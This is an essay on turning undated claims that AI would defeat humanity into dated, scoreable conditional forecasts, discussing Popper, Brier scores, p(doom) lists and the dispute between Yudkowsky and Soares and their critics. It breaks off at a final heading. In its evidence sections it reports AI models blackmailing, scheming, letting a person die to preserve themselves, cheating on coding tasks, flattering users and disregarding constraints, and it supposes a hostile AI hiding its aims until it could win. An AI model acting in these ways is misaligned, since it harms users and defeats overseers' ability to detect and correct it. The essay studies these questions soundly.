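# Turning undated claims that AI would eventually win into testable conditional forecasts

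## What the claim of eventual AI victory says, and what a forecast needs

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. Some writers argue that such a system, called a superintelligence, would eventually defeat humanity if its aims conflicted with human ones, but they seldom say when. Depending on the writer, defeat means that AI systems take control of the world from people or kill everyone.

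An *undated claim* is a claim that something will happen, with no deadline or stated conditions. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome by a deadline, given stated conditions. The best-known statements of eventual AI victory fall somewhere between the two, depending on their exact wording.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The usual support for the claim is a comparison with chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its companion website. On the site's page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they imagine a match against the chess program Stockfish 17. A person would have to play at least as well as the program to predict its moves, but needs no skill to predict the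 winner. They argue that the same is true of AI that acts in the world, and that as a system gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict while it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky had worked out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict different moves for the two men, so for either one he would guess the best move he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player instead affects how much probability he puts on final positions that are wins for Kasparov, as against draws and wins for Mr. G. He also specifies in advance that a resignation counts as a loss. The belief is testable because the rules of chess define a win.

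In the same essay, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the streets and can plan well enough to get there.

Each of these has a counterpart in the AI case, but the goal is the difficult one. Yudkowsky writes that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. Yet he and Soares also hold that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict", a line from the book quoted in SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*. If an AI achieves its goal but nobody knows what that goal is, we can't predict what happens to humanity from the chess comparison alone. The argument needs other premises. One is that a highly intelligent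 system could have almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). Another is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power and resources, including resources that people need to live ("instrumental convergence").

Gyges thinks this is where the certainty goes wrong. He says the argument treats an AI's goals as drawn at random from an enormous space of possibilities, nearly all of them hostile to people, whereas developers train systems on human data and build on existing systems in small steps. He grants that incautious developers could still cause a catastrophe, but denies that they must. His objection does not affect the chess comparison, which is about who would win a conflict, because he disputes whether there would be one. A forecaster can separate these questions by stating the conflict as a condition of the forecast.

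### A decisive strategic advantage

The standard name for winning is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the level needed depends on the holder's situation, so technology that could dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

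People who accept the definition still disagree about what meets it. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, because a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others replied that disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards a great deal. The same participant suggested that the United States might have held such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The participants could not settle whether the term applied, even though these events have a full historical record.

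Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, commented in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared, but he said he would be "quite surprised" if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. Whether the world will prepare as he expected is an open question. His view depends on two conditions that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" leaves unstated, the speed of the change and the readiness of the other side.

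The phrase names a position and is not a prediction. Bostrom's prediction is a separate thesis. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, he holds that an explosive growth in machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of it. This prediction has an outcome and a condition but no date, and "plausible" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

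### The book's central sentence, and why it has no date

Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter. Their central claim is that if any group, anywhere, builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

The outcome is clear, and the condition is explicit but imprecise. People could disagree over whether some future method was "remotely like" those of 2025, and the book doesn't hold firmly to superintelligence as the threshold. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book also argues that an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. The sentence gives no probability, but "will" implies near certainty. It also sets no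 deadline for building the machine or for the deaths that are to follow.

The authors leave out the date on purpose. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, another page on the book's website, divides statements about the future into easy calls and hard calls. Predicting that a technology will arrive can be an easy call, but predicting the year is a hard one. The page's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions and wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. His warning was worth sending even though he could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

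They also point to the record of those who do give dates. The community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in past tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Older evidence is consistent with this record. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 study of past predictions, found that predictors tended to place AI 15 to 25 years in the future and that no category of predictor stood out from the others.

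So the authors have good reason to say that it is hard to predict when a technology will arrive. It is less clear that this excuses the missing deadline. They write that people who need to know "what day of the week it's coming on" are out of luck, but a forecast doesn't have to name a day. Someone who is very unsure can say "30% by 2040 and 60% by 2070", and the spread between the two expresses the uncertainty.

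The time between the building of the machine and humanity's defeat is a second interval, separate from the wait for the machine itself. Szilard's difficulty concerned the wait for the bomb, and nobody needed a date for the first test to say how soon after detonation the explosion would come. Yudkowsky and Soares could likewise decline to say when superintelligence will arrive and still say whether they expect the end within a year of its arrival or within a century. Two of their own examples of easy calls, which Quirk quotes from the book in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, each come with a time by which an observer could check them. One is that a person who buys a lottery ticket tomorrow will not win. The other is an ice cube dropped into hot water, whose outcome anyone can foresee although nobody can trace its molecules "ten minutes later".

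Yudkowsky has separate reasons for withholding a probability. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaint about people exchanging "p(doom)", a single number for one's belief that AI will end in catastrophe. He wants any such number to be conditional on what people do about the danger. He adds that people with the same number may hold wildly different models of the world, that most lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful, and that in practice people use the number to signal their identity. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One reader replied below the post that this question treats prevention as all or nothing, when any policy leaves some chance of extinction, and that Yudkowsky doesn't say how small a chance would be acceptable.

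He demands a number that depends on action, which is a conditional probability, and this is what the forecasters also want.

### Three readings of "AI would win"

People who say AI would eventually win may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

People who say that AI would eventually win may mean that it will win at some time, whatever anyone does. Such statements are easy to make when they have no time limit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out that the probability of human extinction "in the limit" is one, since humanity cannot outlast the universe, and that people who quote a p(doom) must therefore mean extinction soon, say within a hundred years. AI victory is a narrower event than extinction, and its probability need not reach one. But for both events, the probability that it has happened by year *T*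 can only rise or stay level as *T* moves later. Someone who puts 95% on eventual AI victory is therefore committed only to putting no more than 95% on victory by any particular date. They could consistently put 90% on victory by 2040, or 1%.

They may instead mean that AI will win if someone builds a certain system. This is what the book's central sentence amounts to, and it calls for a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. For events *A* and *B*,

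P(*A* given *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*).

Take 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them somebody builds the system by 2050, and in 30 of those 40 AI has also taken control by then. The conditional probability of AI control by 2050, given that the system is built by then, is 30/40, or 75%.

Or they may mean that AI will win by a given date, all things considered. If AI cannot win without the system, the probability in the same example is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Both figures follow from the same beliefs, and the gap between them can be much larger. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would be fatal, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone builds it by 2050, should put the risk by 2050 at just under 5%. One reader of the post on p(doom) expected endless frustration from people confusing the two, with one person quoting a risk that assumes developers build superintelligence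 soon and with present techniques, and another taking it as a forecast of what will actually happen.

### The four parts of a forecast, and its score

A forecast that anyone can score needs an outcome, a deadline, a probability and any conditions it depends on. The statements above have only some of these.

| Statement | Outcome | Deadline | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish beats a human at chess | A win under the rules | End of the game | They play a match | Near certainty, implied |
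| An AI has a decisive strategic advantage | The power to dominate the world | None | None | None |
| Bostrom's thesis, in outline | Extinction of human civilization | None | An explosion in machine intelligence | "Plausible" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's central sentence | Death of everyone on Earth | None | Superintelligence, built with roughly current techniques and understanding | Near certainty, implied |

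The outcome needs wording that allows for *resolution*, which means deciding by a rule fixed in advance whether the event happened. Yudkowsky's remark about resignation was a small rule of this kind. Loose wording can matter as much as a difference of opinion. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI forecasting systems gave 7% and 8.8% on a question that nobody can check until 2040. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. That five-point range was wider than the 1.8-point gap between the two systems.

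The simplest way to grade a resolved forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster says that if a company releases an AI system that passes a certain test by the end of 2028, there is an 80% chance that a certain event follows by the end of 2030. If a company releases such a system but the event doesn't happen by the end of 2030, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it does happen, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If no company releases such a system by the end of 2028, the forecast is *void* and receives no score.

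One bad score proves little, since an event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five. But over many forecasts, the rule penalizes exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 80% and states it can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the same forecaster states 100%, because "will" sounds stronger than "probably will", the expected score is worse, at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. To score the book's central sentence this way, someone would first have to replace "will" with a probability, and then set a date on which the outcome is recorded as 0 if humanity has survived.

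## Why a claim without a date resists scoring and revision

If people still run the world in 2100, anyone who predicted that AI would defeat humanity by 2050 will have been wrong. But someone who predicted only that AI would eventually defeat humanity could say that it may still happen, and could say the same in any later year.

### What a finite record can show

The philosopher of science Karl Popper observed that a bare statement that something exists can be proved but not refuted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove the statement, but searching a forest and finding none would not refute it, because there could be one in the next forest. A universal statement such as "all swans are white" has the opposite weakness, because one black swan would refute it but no number of white swans could prove it. "AI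 will defeat humanity at some time" is a statement that a year exists in which AI wins, so a year without an AI victory does not refute it.

Popper tested theories against statements of the form "There is an X at Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of a perpetual motion machine in a particular region of space and time. Y specifies where and when observers should look. Adding a deadline to the claim that AI would eventually win similarly limits the search to a fixed period.

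Computer scientists have a formal version of the distinction, which they use to reason about how programs behave. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of the second. ("Safety" here is unrelated to AI safety, and "good" only marks the event that the property requires.) The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a library system in which anyone who requests a book eventually gets a chance to borrow it. A reader who has waited three years can't show that the system has failed, because the book may come tomorrow and only an endless wait would violate the property.

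*Safety and Liveness*, a set of lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), defines a property *L* as a set of infinite sequences of states. *L* is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside *L* has a "bad prefix", an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy *L*. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be continued into an infinite sequence in *L*.

History can be treated as the sequence, with one state per year. However long people have stayed in charge, AI could still win the next year, so "AI wins at some time" has no bad prefix. Any history through the end of 2050 in which AI has not won is a bad prefix for "AI wins by the end of 2050". The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, as when a programmer replaces "the system eventually responds" with "the system responds within ten seconds".

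| Claim | Can observers confirm it at some date? | Can observers refute it at some date? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will win at some time | Yes, if anyone survives the win | No |
| AI will never win | No | Yes, if anyone survives the win |
| AI will win by the end of 2050 | Yes, if anyone survives the win | Yes, at the start of 2051 |
| If someone builds superintelligence, AI will win within ten years | Yes, if someone builds it and anyone survives the win | Yes, ten years after someone builds it |

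The "No" in the first row has one exception. If an asteroid killed everyone in 2300, AI could never defeat humanity, and "AI wins at some time" would be false. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and this claim is, strictly, a mixture of the two. The safety part is that nothing else ends humanity first, and the liveness part is that eventually either AI wins or something else ends humanity. The exception doesn't help a forecaster, because nobody would be alive after the asteroid to note that the claim was false.

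An undated claim that AI will win can also be impossible to confirm. If winning means that AI kills everyone, nobody would be left to record it, and living observers could only ever report "not yet". With a deadline, such as extinction by 2050, people alive in 2051 could mark the forecast as wrong, but nobody could ever mark it as right. A forecaster who cared only about the recorded score would therefore always forecast a 0% chance of extinction. The problem is smaller if winning means that AI takes control and people survive, since the survivors would know what had happened.

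### Conditional predictions and prophecies

Popper also had a separate objection to large claims about the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished conditional predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold. Those conditions continue to hold because the solar system is isolated from other systems and its motions repeat. Popper concluded that nobody could derive long-range prophecies about human society this way, because society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

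He also argued that no society can predict by scientific means what it will know in the future, so it can't predict the part of its history that depends on that knowledge.

Someone who says that AI will win whatever anyone does is making a prophecy in Popper's sense. The claim includes a forecast about knowledge, that nobody will learn how to make a superintelligence safe in time. People who are sure that engineers will solve the problem are also forecasting knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this part of the objection by making their central claim conditional on methods and understanding close to today's.

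Stating the claim as a conditional doesn't make it refutable, because it sets no limit on the time between the building of a superintelligence and the deaths. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2040 and humanity is still alive in 2060, the deaths could still come in 2061.

### What twenty quiet years should change

A date also lets people revise a belief while they wait. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AI will eventually defeat humanity, and 20 years pass in which it doesn't. How sure they should be then depends on when they expected it to happen.

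Suppose AI eventually wins in 80 of 100 equally likely futures and never wins in the other 20. If the 80 wins are spread evenly over the next 25 years, 64 of them come by year 20. If AI hasn't won by then, those 64 futures are ruled out. That leaves 16 futures in which AI wins later and 20 in which it never does, so the probability that AI eventually wins falls from 80% to 16/36, or 44%. If the wins are spread evenly over 100 years instead, 20 years without a win rules out only 16 futures, and the probability falls to 64/84, or 76%. If they are spread over 1,000 years, it rules out 1.6 futures, and the probability falls to 78.4/98.4, or 79.7%.

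In general, if *p* is the initial belief that AI ever wins, *N* the number of years over which the forecaster spreads it evenly, and *t* the number of years without a win (up to *N*), then

P(AI ever wins, given no win by year *t*) = *p*(1 − *t*/*N*) / (1 − *pt*/*N*).

The same three people would also have given very different forecasts for the first 20 years. The table shows these forecasts with their Brier scores (lower is better).

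| Years over which the 80% is spread | Forecast of a win within 20 years | Score if AI doesn't win | Score if AI wins | Belief that AI ever wins, after 20 years without a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 0.41 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.03 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.0003 | 0.97 | 79.7% |

All three began by saying "80%", and a listener who heard only that number could not tell them apart. Someone who doesn't say how their 80% is spread over time is not obliged to make any particular revision as years pass without a win. They can stay at 80%, or go slightly lower, and say that they always had the long run in mind. Nobody can show that they are being inconsistent, because they never said how likely a win was by any given date.

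Near certainty makes the belief harder to shift even when the forecaster gives a spread. At 99% over 25 years, 20 quiet years lower the belief only to 95%. At 100% they don't lower it at all, because the forecaster has ruled out every future without a win. The belief stays at 100% until the 25 years run out, when it turns out to be false. So if someone says that AI "will" win and means it literally, only a missed deadline could change their mind, and if they give no deadline, the passing of time can't change it at all.

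The calculation assumes that the claim is partly about how long superintelligence will take to arrive. Someone might instead claim only that superintelligence would be fatal if anyone built it. That person's confidence should not change after twenty years in which nobody builds it, because those years provide no evidence about whether it would be fatal. Strong evidence against the claim would come from people living alongside a superintelligence for that long.

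Some critics treat the fact that a predicted event hasn't happened as evidence of a definite strength. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) discusses the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that an "ultraintelligent" machine could redesign itself faster and better than human engineers, setting off runaway improvement. El Louadi writes that sixty years later nobody had observed the conditions such a catastrophe would require, such as sustained self-improvement without human direction. He concludes that this long absence demands a Bayesian update, a revision of probability in light of evidence, toward skepticism about near-term catastrophe.

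He is right that the lack of a win so far should lower belief that AI will ever win, but he doesn't say what spread of dates he is arguing against. Someone who in 1965 had put 80% on an eventual AI victory, spread evenly over 100 years, should have come down to 62% by 2025. With a spread of 1,000 years, they should have come down only to 79%. His conclusion about the near term also doesn't follow from the lack of a win alone. On the 100-year spread, the chance of a win in the next 20 years rose from 16% in 1965 to 31% in 2025, because an eventual win had fewer years left in which to happen. On other spreads, both the near-term chance and the chance of an eventual win would fall.

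El Louadi also cites evidence about how AI systems improve, including the smooth relation between computing power and performance and the human origin of the major design advances. This evidence could change a belief much more than the passage of time does, provided that the other side had said beforehand what it expected to see. It can also go out of date, and his record stops in November 2025.

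### Being "merely early"

People whose predictions fail often say they were wrong only about the timing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. When he went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, many had kept their underlying views. One of their standard defenses was that the event was still coming.

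Popper thought that Marxism began as a scientific theory because it made real predictions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that when those predictions failed, Marx's followers added new assumptions to reconcile the theory with events, until no event could count against it. Not everyone accepts this history, and some philosophers think Popper attributed views to Marx that he didn't hold.

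The defense can also be correct. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had been Popper's student, asked what would have happened if astronomers had failed to find Neptune where Newton's physics said it should be. He argued that they would have kept Newton's physics and blamed the Earth's atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. Scientists routinely protect a good theory in this way, and Lakatos thought they gave one up only when a whole line of research slowly declined.

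A numerical example shows when "merely early" is a fair excuse and when it is an empty one. Suppose a forecaster, unsure how fast AI will progress, puts 40% on a win spread evenly over 25 years, 40% on a win spread evenly over 100 years, and 20% on no win ever. Twenty years without a win rule out most of the fast scenario but little of the slow one. Of the probability she still gives to a win, 80% now belongs to the slow scenario, up from 50%. She can therefore fairly say that if AI wins, it will probably take longer than she thought. But her probability that AI ever wins has also fallen, from 80% to 67%. Someone who moves the date but keeps the 80% is ignoring the evidence that AI may never win.

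Someone who makes an undated claim never has to offer the excuse that they were just early, as Tetlock's experts did, because the claim gives no date by which it should come true.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

The best-known attack of this kind on Yudkowsky and Soares is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They object mainly to the lack of predictions about existing AI systems, and less to the lack of a date. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say at the start, their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

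Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods produce AI systems with aims very unlike human ones. Barnett and colleagues argue that, if this is right, the consequences should be visible in systems that developers have already trained with those methods. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. But they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has testable consequences only for future superintelligence.

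Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares handle evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to talk that way and many different goals could produce the same talk. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same could be said of anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies are consistent with that plan, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

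Popper objected that followers of psychoanalysis could explain every possible human action and so could predict none. A theory about AI has the same problem if it treats kind behavior as evidence that an AI is hiding its aims and cruel behavior as evidence of what those aims are, because no behavior could count against it.

Barnett and colleagues also write that people give AI systems new tools and powers every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone, though the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. This is hard to square with their main charge, because if the theory does predict that, it is testable, and by their account it has failed a test. They could reply that an earlier version of the theory made the prediction and failed, and that Yudkowsky and Soares later adjusted it to fit. Barnett and colleagues do say that the two men neither foresaw language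 models nor expected systems this capable to be so easy to make friendly. This would be the kind of charge Popper brought against the Marxists, and proving it would require the earlier predictions in writing.

The charge also concerns only one part of the argument for AI victory, which is whether AI systems would have hostile aims. It doesn't settle who would win if they did.

### What the book offers as evidence

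Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behavior of existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of case that they say fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reproduce the list:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, engaged in blackmail and scheming and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
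- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

So the theory does apply to earlier systems. Barnett and colleagues reply that the list supports the opposite conclusion. They think a theory of "human drives" explains the cases better, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behavior is rare.

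S.K., who annotated the essay passage by passage on the forum LessWrong, gives a stranger example. GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, and two Claude models showed the same interest in spirals. The human drive behind that is hard to name. S.K. also notes that nobody had tricked Grok into its outburst, and says an employee had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. S.K. doubts that human drives would be reassuring anyway, since people with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis.

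Neither theory rules out much as it stands. People have done nearly every kind of harm, so "human drives" can explain almost any bad behavior by a machine. "Alien drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness" can explain both the good behavior and the exceptions. Such a dispute could be settled if the parties did what Popper asked and agreed beforehand on which observations would refute the theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares drew up their list from cases that had already happened, and Barnett and colleagues classified the cases after reading the list.

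### Dangers that give no early sign

Defenders of the book also make a more basic argument, that some dangers don't appear until it is too late. A reader who answered Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum argued that the dangerous behavior may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. The reader said that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the setting as a toy, although the researchers only wanted to show that the behavior was plausible. The reader concluded that logical arguments must count as well as experiments.

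S.K. suggests that the signs might be missing because no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. S.K. adds that today's leading models probably know when someone is testing them. This weakens the comparison with the cookies. An ordinary colleague could poison the office, so the fact that they don't is good evidence about colleagues. We learn much less from a machine not trying to take over when it couldn't succeed.

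The strength of the reply depends on how AI systems gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, and the ideas have to work after it on the first attempt. Barnett and colleagues deny that the line is so sharp. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where people would see problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes.

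But a middle range would produce warnings only if some systems acted on hostile aims before they were sure of winning. A patient system could pass through the whole range without revealing its aims. Barnett and colleagues have good reason to expect a middle range, since most technologies develop gradually, but they don't show that a hostile system would reveal itself there.

The defenders are also right that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Nobody doubts that all men are mortal, but the philosopher Grover Maxwell pointed out that this is unfalsifiable, because anyone now alive might still die next year. Popper answered that we rely on a stronger statement that we can test, such as that all men die before the age of 150. He said only that an untestable theory was not science, not that it had to be false or worthless.

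None of this excuses leaving out a deadline, though. If a danger gives no early signs, a forecaster has reason to make no predictions about the period before it, but can still estimate how long it will take to arrive. A radioactive atom gives no sign that it is about to decay, but a physicist who knows that its half-life is one minute can put the chance of decay at 50% within the first minute and 99.9% within ten. The physicist can draw on observations of many other atoms, so an AI forecaster would need to give a much wider range of dates.

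### Khlaaf's objection, and a forecast that has a date

The dispute reached the general press in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned, saying the company's work was too dangerous. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said scientific claims have to be falsifiable ("You need to be able to prove or disprove them") so they don't become like religious arguments.

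Khlaaf objects partly to the missing mechanism. If someone says AI could seize nuclear weapons, she can reply that operators keep nuclear facilities disconnected from the internet, and that the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's facilities only because somebody carried it in on a USB drive. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related demand in the same report. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which he accepted in a debate, but he wanted laws to be based on measurable evidence.

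Soares answered that the method doesn't matter. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. This is the chess argument again, and it is a fair answer to someone who won't believe in a defeat until they have seen the plan. But it leaves Khlaaf no method to check, and if the claim also has no deadline, no one can check it at all.

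However, a single outcome cannot "prove or disprove" a probability between 0% and 100%. In the same report, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, gives an estimate that does have a time limit, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction within 10 years above 10%. Suppose he had said exactly 10%, and everyone is alive in 2036. That would not disprove his estimate, which gave survival a 90% chance, and his Brier score would be an excellent 0.01. A skeptic who had said 1% would score 0.0001. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then favor the skeptic, but only by 52% to 48%. The deadline makes the estimate possible to score, but one result is still very weak evidence about who was right. To learn more before 2036, the two would need questions that resolve sooner and on which they disagree.

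New possible evidence keeps appearing. According to Scripps News, OpenAI had just disclosed new cases of what it called misalignment, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". Yudkowsky and Soares could add this to their list of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues could answer that people ignore rules all the time.

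## Risk estimates that leave out their time horizon

Hubinger attached a deadline to his estimate, but few people do. The best-known online list of p(doom) figures had 39 entries in November 2026, ranging from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 0% to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% or more. Only four entries gave a time horizon, meaning the period that the probability covers, and they gave it only in the notes.

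Hubinger's estimate covers the decade from 2026, and Yampolskiy's covers the next 100 years. A software engineer who calls himself "15" puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at less than 1%. Paul Christiano's figure covers the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, so it has a fixed length but no calendar date. A decade also appears in the note on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20%, but it is the period in which he thought AI might reach human-level ability, which was one input to his estimate. The remaining 34 entries include no time period.

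### Horizons that the list dropped

Some of these people gave a horizon that the list omits. The list gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate as 10%, but in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten within the next hundred years. Even the news article the list cites for his figure has "this century" in its headline.

The compilers list Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at 5–50% with a date of May 2025, but the number comes from a 2011 interview on LessWrong. In it, Legg distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years, and gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year. The compilers left out the one-year horizon and made the estimate look 14 years newer than it is.

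So the count of four reflects the list more than the people on it. Finding out how many of them left out the horizon themselves would require checking all 39 original statements.

Others leave the date out themselves, at least in the sentence people quote. One is Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. On the list, his number is conditional on somebody creating superintelligence, but it still has no deadline, so it could mean 50% by 2030 or by 2130.

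In a footnote to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) remarks that Irving states no time horizon. He also reports someone else's much bolder estimate of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. That estimate has a deadline and a condition, so people can check it by the end of the decade, though most readers will find the number extreme.

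### The case against "p(doom)", and the replies

Isaac King, a LessWrong writer, argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people worried about AI should stop using the term "p(doom)". His first objection is that nobody knows what it refers to. It could be the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It could also be the probability that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King says there are about ten more possibilities.

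He points out that people who disagree about these numbers may be disagreeing about different things, such as whether large language models can become AGI at all, or how hard it would be to give a superintelligence safe aims. The time horizon affects which of these questions matters most. If language models can't become AGI, a ten-year estimate should fall a lot, because researchers would have little time to invent a replacement, while a 200-year estimate need hardly change.

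King also thinks explicit probabilities are unpersuasive. Most people find them odd, he writes, and attaching them to a claim that already sounds odd makes both easier to dismiss. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks the number has become a way to signal group membership, which gives people a reason to state a high one whatever they believe. He would rather say "It's risky" to a general audience.

One reader answered that this invites the reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and saw no way to rebut that without probabilities. King conceded that probabilities are fair once the other side has raised them. Other defenders say that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as "my p(doom) is 50%", and that anyone unsure what a number means can ask. Critics of the term answer that vagueness does little harm when it is obvious, but does harm when two people exchange precise-looking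 numbers without realizing they are talking about different events.

Liron Shapira, who asks the guests on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), makes a more practical defense. He agrees that haggling over 30% or 70% would waste time. But he says that more than a third of his guests either fall outside 10% to 90% or object to giving a probability at all, and that their views on policy often follow from this. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, at more than 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, at less than 0.1%. Shapira thought the two became much easier to follow once they had given their numbers.

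He may well be right about that debate, but we can't tell from the numbers alone, because Tegmark's and Ball's figures conflict only if they cover similar outcomes over similar periods. None of the replies to King gives a reason to leave out the period, which can be stated as briefly as "by 2050".

The same confusion can arise between surveys. *Existential risk from AI survey results* presents answers from 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One reader was surprised that the answers differed so much from earlier estimates, since many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organizations. The reader suggested that those estimates might have covered only the next 100 years, when the people who made them perhaps didn't expect transformative AI. If so, the two groups might not have disagreed.

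### An experiment with the wording

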